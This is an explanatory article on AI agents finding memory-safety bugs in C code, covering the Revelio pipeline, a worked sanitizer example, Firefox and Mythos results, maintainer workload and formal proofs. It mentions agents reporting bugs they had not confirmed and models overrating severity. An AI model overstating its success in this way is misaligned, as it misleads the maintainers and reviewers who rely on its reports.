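In Pinzger and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged more than half of the functions that programmers had already fixed. Yet in February 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 new security flaws in Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. These results are compatible because the first is the rate at which a model flagged fixed code, while the second is a count of the new flaws a model found.

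In a test on single functions, every wrong verdict counts against the model. In an audit, the model can read other files and run the program, so its first verdict is only a suspicion. If running the program doesn't confirm the suspicion, the mistake has used some computing time but no reviewer sees it. The number of bugs found also leaves out the bugs missed. A search that catches one bug in ten will still find 22 in a program with 220.

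In the audit of 10,000 functions, 11 of the 3,803 alarms were real bugs. If an agent tried to trigger every alarm by running the program, and succeeded with seven of the real bugs and none of the false alarms, the reviewer would get seven correct reports instead of 3,803 alarms that take 950 hours to read. All the improvement would come from running the program, because the model's verdicts would be no more accurate than before.

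Willison (2026) reproduces a former vulnerability researcher's argument that bug hunting may suit language models better than any other programming task, partly because tools respond to each attempt, showing the model whether it is making progress. Reading more code also helps. In Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, a developer at the database company found no more bugs with Claude Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6 in a limited comparison, but got fewer false positives. The newer model read more of the surrounding code to make sure the bug could really occur.

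### How Revelio turns a suspicion into a report

*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly available system that searches whole C and C++ projects for memory-safety bugs. The first stage has four steps and uses a cheap model, and the second uses a stronger one.

1. A script lists the source files, leaves out test code and splits each file into functions. It also notes which parameters the code uses without checking them for null or for length.
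2. Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises each file, then goes over it several more times from different angles, such as how features interact, which arguments lack checks, and what each function does by itself. It writes down each suspicion as a JSON record with the lines involved and the conditions needed.
3. Revelio drops suspicions that aren't about memory safety or that outside input can't reach. It merges duplicates and notes which sanitizer should detect each error.
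4. It looks for a test harness, a small runnable program that passes input to part of the code, whose compiled form contains the suspect function. It then ranks the suspicions by whether a harness can reach them, how severe they look and how confident the model was.

In the second stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests one suspected bug at a time. It reads the harness to work out the input format, writes a Python script that generates an input, and runs the program with a sanitizer on. If the input triggers no error, the model gets the sanitizer's output and tries again. When it submits an input, Revelio runs the program once more in a fresh process and reports a bug only if the sanitizer flags an error again. This guards against the agent misreading a log or overstating its success.

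Splitting the work into stages changes what makes a good prompt. A wording that only makes a model answer "yes" more often is useless when the verdict is final. It can help in Revelio's first stage, because a later step removes false alarms but no later step recovers bugs the model missed. However, each extra suspicion uses up attempts in the more resource-intensive stage.

### The running example, executed

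`fan_speed` needs a harness to run it before it can go through the same stages. This harness uses the first byte of its input as the channel.

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int fan_speed(int channel);

int main(void)
{
    printf("%d\n", fan_speed(getchar()));
    return 0;
}
```

With helper A, the first stage might produce this record:

```text
function:    fan_speed
suspicion:   temp is unset at "temp > 70" if read_sensor fails
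condition:   a channel outside 0 to 7, which the input controls
weakness:    CWE-457
sanitizer:   MemorySanitizer
harness:     fan_test
```

The second stage then needs an input that meets the condition. The byte with value 9 will do:

```text
clang -g -fsanitize=memory fan.c harness.c -o fan_test
printf '\011' | ./fan_test
```

The helper returns −1 without storing anything, and MemorySanitizer reports an uninitialised value at the comparison. With AddressSanitizer, the same program prints 40 or 100 and exits normally, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the suspicion was false. On the patched version, channel 9 prints 100 and MemorySanitizer reports nothing.

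For some other versions of the code, this method gives a different answer from the sample prompt, which covered any value of the argument.

| Code | Uninitialised read for some argument? | Likely result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, helper A | Yes | Channel 9 triggers a report |
| Original, helper B | No | No input works, so no report |
| Original, helper A, but the program only ever passes 0 to 7 | Yes | No report, because no outside input reaches the bug |
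| Patched, helper C | Yes | No report, unless the test can simulate a disconnected sensor |

Helper B can mislead a single verdict, but here it only wastes a few attempts. Whether the third row counts as a miss is a matter of definition, because Revelio deliberately discards bugs that only a badly behaved caller inside the program could trigger. The last row is a real miss. The bug can occur in use, but the input doesn't control the condition that causes it.

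### Nineteen finds for $300

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects, ranging from 25,000 to 911,000 lines of code. All seven had spent five to eight years in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Revelio found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The median run took 65 minutes, and the whole search cost about $300, or $16 per vulnerability. On average, each project cost $12 for the first stage, which generates suspicions, and $31 for the second, which tests them.

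One of the discovered bugs had been in OpenEXR, a library for image files, for ten years. The affected code reads a list of strings in which each entry begins with a length. That length takes up two bytes if the previous entry was longer than 255 bytes, but the code doesn't check that the current entry has two bytes. To trigger the bug, a file must pass several earlier checks and contain a very long entry followed by a very short one. A fuzzer would have to produce such a file through random changes, while a model that has read the code can write one deliberately.

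Maintainers fixed ten of the 19 bugs within about two weeks. Hou and colleagues estimate that about half are low-severity. Seven were integer overflows, seven were heap buffer overflows, four were out-of-bounds accesses, and one was an integer underflow. None was an uninitialised read or a use-after-free, so this search gives no direct evidence of how well Revelio finds bugs like the one in `fan_speed`, although it can use MemorySanitizer.

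Revelio's false-positive rate was zero, largely because it reports only errors that a sanitizer has confirmed. But maintainers may not regard a confirmed error as a vulnerability. The team filed 16 null dereferences from the same projects as ordinary bugs, and people still had to decide which findings mattered.

Hou and colleagues ran a comparison with general coding agents on 100 projects from the CyberGym benchmark, each with one known memory-safety vulnerability. To save money, they told every system which file contained the vulnerability. The total costs below are calculated from the published cost per vulnerability.

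| System | Reports | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Known bugs found (of 100) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 31 | 28% | 31 | $190 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 97 | 39 | 60% | 39 | $350 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 107 | 55 | 49% | 53 | $890 |
| Revelio | 175 | 175 | 0% | 69 | $1,590 |

Revelio outperformed its rivals while using cheaper models. The paper calls the costs similar, which is fair for the cost per vulnerability, but in total Revelio cost almost twice as much as Claude Code and over four times as much as Codex. Some of its lead may come from searching longer. Some of the unconfirmed reports had test inputs that didn't work when rerun, and a few of those bugs may have been real.

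Hou and colleagues suggest that AI agents are close to solving memory-safety vulnerability detection, if the benchmark is representative. That seems too strong, because Revelio missed 31 of the 100 bugs even though it was given the file, and CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer had already triggered all of them. Memorised answers are less likely to be a problem, because results were similar on ten flaws that became public after all the models were released.

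The benchmark also gives a rough price for testing a suspicion. Revelio passed at most five suspicions per project to the second stage, so each one cost at least $3, including the first stage. At that price, testing all 3,803 alarms from the earlier example would cost $12,000 or more, which is probably still less than paying an expert for 950 hours.

### How much a prompt can do alone

A user could describe Revelio's procedure in a prompt and leave the rest to the agent. Hou and colleagues tested this, using Sonnet 4.6 throughout. The total costs are again calculated.

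| Set-up | Confirmed | Known bugs found | Not confirmed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to find vulnerabilities | 6 | 60% | 33% | $100 |
| Prompt describes the two stages | 7 | 60% | 22% | $103 |
| Prompt also demands a written list of suspicions first | 11 | 60% | 31% | $116 |
| Revelio enforces the stages | 14 | 80% | 0% | $118 |

The paper concludes that prompting is not enough and that the gains come from enforcement. Total spending was nearly equal here, which makes this a fairer comparison than the larger one, but the sample is tiny. With the plain request, the agent found six vulnerabilities, including 60% of the known ones, so there were at most ten known ones, and the rise to 80% amounts to at most two bugs. Making the model write out its suspicions before testing any added four confirmed vulnerabilities, and enforcing the stages added three more. The wording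 of the prompt therefore mattered a good deal for finding bugs, but it didn't stop the agent from reporting things it hadn't confirmed.

### Firefox and the companies' own programmes

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched Firefox for security flaws. The team first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for old flaws in old versions of the browser. It found many, but they might have been in its training data, so the team moved on to the current version. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Three researchers confirmed it, and by the time they had filed the report the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

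According to Anthropic, the model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files in total, and the team submitted 112 reports. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla says it fixed more than 100 of the bugs. So nearly all the reports described something worth fixing, but only about one in five was a security flaw.

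Mozilla's engineers said three things made them trust the reports: a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the bug, and a proposed patch. Anthropic also credits tools that let the model check its work as it went. The sanitizer plays this role in Revelio.

Later models have found far more. The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after a search with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the internet company Cloudflare flagged 2,000 bugs in its own software, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic's scan of open-source code produced 23,019 candidates. According to CyberScoop, reviewers examined 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed over 90% as valid but only about 62% as high or critical. CyberScoop puts the number of scanned projects at more than 1,000, while Help Net Security gave 281, so finds per project are hard to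 calculate. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* reported that an unreleased model had found critical flaws in Chrome, Safari, Windows, Android and Linux, several of which would let an attacker take control of a device with little or no user action.

Google and OpenAI have similar programmes, but their published results are harder to assess. Hou and colleagues describe Google's Big Sleep as a pioneer of the method, with agents that suspect a bug, build a test input and confirm the bug with a sanitizer. OpenAI reports that its tool, Aardvark, detected 92% of a set of known and artificial vulnerabilities. That figure can't be compared with Revelio's 69% without the list of bugs or the number of false alarms. Hou and colleagues found no scientific evaluation of how well any of the companies' tools detect known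 memory-safety bugs in whole projects.

### What the reports cost their readers

curl, a program and library for transferring data, is written in C and runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers used to pay for reports of security flaws. In 2026 they ended the payments, because, as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains, the number of AI-generated reports had exploded and each took hours to validate. GitHub had the same trouble with its own scheme and split it into a public and a private one in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

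curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is not hostile to the technology. Sethi, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, quotes Stenberg as writing that AI analysers are significantly better at finding security flaws than traditional ones. The two positions fit together once the reader's time enters the calculation. If a report takes three hours to check and 5% of reports are right, a maintainer spends 60 hours per real bug. If the report comes with an input that reproduces the error, takes half an hour to check and is right 90% of the time, the cost is about 33 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) Both kinds of report can come from the same model.

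GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot that tried to produce only the second kind. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes, taking about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of those fixes had reached users.

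These are good results, but most of the precision came from people. Of the six projects, only the image editor ImageMagick is written mainly in C, so a sanitizer would not have helped with most of the findings. An ImageMagick maintainer said that security reports used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand, before any work on the fix, and that the checked reports made this much faster. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

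Large companies have met the same limit. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as struggling to repair the flaws that Claude Mythos found in its code. Wrong severity ratings make the backlog harder to manage. Among 27 findings that Help Net Security discusses, the model misjudged the severity of 14 and rated 13 of those too high.

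Correct bug reports can also burden maintainers. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) describes filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and personally checking as many as possible, but still wonders whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were worth the maintainers' attention. That argument is weak for security flaws, because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never produce, but it's stronger for crashes that no attacker could exploit.

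### Bugs that no sanitizer recognises

A sanitizer works on any C program because it always enforces the same rule, that a program must not use memory before storing something in it. Other rules are specific to one program. With helper B, `fan_speed` contains no uninitialised read, but the fan still idles when a reading fails, which the C language allows. To detect this fault, a tool would need the requirement that the fan run at full speed when there is no reading.

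Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines such cases. A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule that the program should obey but that often isn't written down. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before the fix for each of 21 known bugs in the database SQLite and three image and compression libraries. The model had to infer the invariant in one condition and was given it in the other. A bug counted as found if the model found it in at least one of three runs.

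| Method | Found, invariant withheld | Found, invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model writes informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model assists a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The model directs symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The simplest methods did best, and knowing the invariant nearly doubled the number of bugs the agent found. BugStone's rules had a similar effect on single functions. In both cases, a reader who knows what the code must do only has to check whether it does it. Models also improved rapidly. Without the invariant, an agent found one of the 21 bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.5, five using Opus 4.5, and 15 using Mythos 5.2.

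However, the grading relied on a fixed version of the code, which doesn't exist for an undiscovered bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the grader ran each on the code from before and after the fix. If the results differed, the input had triggered the bug. In a real audit, somebody would have to decide which of the 1,000 results was wrong. The study therefore measures how often the model can trigger a bug when every result is judged correctly, but not how many false alarms it would raise in practice. The approach can clearly work in some cases, because a separate search found new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before running them inside the kernel.

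When no judge is available, the model can write the check itself. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties that should always hold, and tests them on many generated inputs. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. The model may still infer a property that the programmer never intended.

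The other substitute is human review. In one bug-finding project, Anthropic had three experts review only the highest-priority candidates, at an average of one hour per bug. It dropped any candidate that one of them doubted, and its own researchers then checked the rest. For an uninitialised read, MemorySanitizer gives comparable assurance in the time it takes to run the program.

### What a failed search proves

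Running the code can confirm only a "yes" verdict, meaning that a bug exists. When an agent finds no input that triggers a suspected bug, the code may be safe, or the agent may not have tried the right input.

The strength of the evidence depends on recall. Suppose a file has a 10% chance of containing a memory-safety bug, and that a search of it has a recall of 69%, as Revelio did on CyberGym. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a bug falls to

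(0.10 × 0.31) / (0.10 × 0.31 + 0.90) ≈ 3.3%.

That reduction is useful and much larger than a single weak verdict provides, but it is an average over the kinds of bug in the benchmark. If the tests can't simulate a broken sensor, recall is zero for a bug that only a broken sensor can trigger. The search then doesn't change the chance that the file contains such a bug.

A successful search can leave many vulnerabilities behind, so it doesn't show that the remaining code is sound. For example, Firefox 148 included most of the fixes from the search with Opus 4.6. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 more vulnerabilities, over ten times as many. Some may have been in newly written code, but two releases replace only a small part of a browser.

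A proof can support a "no" in a way that a search can't. For the patched `fan_speed` with helper A, the claim to prove is that, for every value of `channel`, the program reaches `temp > 70` only if `temp` has a value. Two cases are enough:

- If `channel` is from 0 to 7, the helper stores a reading before it returns 0, so `temp` has a value at the comparison.
- If `channel` is anything else, the helper returns −1, and `fan_speed` returns 100 without reaching the comparison.

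Together, these cases cover all of the roughly 4.3 billion values a typical `int` can hold. The second case fails on the original version because nothing stops the program from reaching the comparison. The failure shows exactly which channels cause the bug.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Real programs need far longer proofs, and until recently experts had to write them over several years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz. The proofs concern the compiled code, not the source.

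OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method, which starts from fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many inputs to check that it doesn't crash. The team automatically converted these tests into formal claims that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a crash, and Claude then had to prove them. Rocq, a proof checker, verified every step. The proofs take up about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because a proof that Rocq accepts is correct no matter how it was produced.

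The attempts at proof also exposed bugs, because a proof could not succeed where the code was faulty. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 fuzz-test entry points to the 123 libraries. It doesn't cover functions that none of these tests can reach, or inputs of 64 megabytes or more. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type that few desktop computers or phones use. They don't apply to the same source compiled for another processor, because the instructions are different, and changing the source means proving it again.

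A proof establishes only the claim that someone chose to prove. In the running example, comparing a leftover value doesn't crash the program, so a proof that `fan_speed` never crashes could be valid even for the original version, which contains the bug. The proof rules out an uninitialised read only if the claim counts reading unset memory as an error.

Other groups are already reducing the limit on processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and servers. Leip believes it is the first of its kind. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used Google DeepMind's system to prove security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, for the ARM processors in most phones. These properties go beyond crashes.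 For example, they proved that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people do have to trust, so the hard part for a human reviewer is now checking that the claim means what it should.

### Checking a claimed AI audit

These questions are a way to judge an announcement that an AI system has audited a piece of C code.

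| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What do the numbers count? | Suspicions, errors that someone reproduced and flaws that maintainers fixed can differ by a factor of a hundred. |
| What confirmed each finding? | Ideally a sanitizer, in a fresh run that the agent didn't control. For uninitialised reads it has to be MemorySanitizer or an equivalent. |
| Can an outsider repeat it? | The report should include the input, the command and the exact version of the code. |
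| How many findings did reviewers reject? | A total of confirmed bugs means little without the number examined, and who examined them. |
| Who rated the severity? | The model's own ratings tend to be too high. |
| Which code did the search reach? | Files, entry points and build settings, and whether the tests could simulate failing hardware or a full disk. |
| What share of known bugs did the same set-up find? | A figure for the type of bug in question, measured on flaws newer than the model's training data. |
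| How much did the search cost, and how many runs did it take? | A system that found twice as much may have spent twice as much. |
| Does "no bugs found" rest on a search or a proof? | For a search, the recall. For a proof, the exact property, the largest input, the processor and the version. |
| Who will fix what it found? | Proposed patches, with tests showing that the bug is gone and the program still works. |
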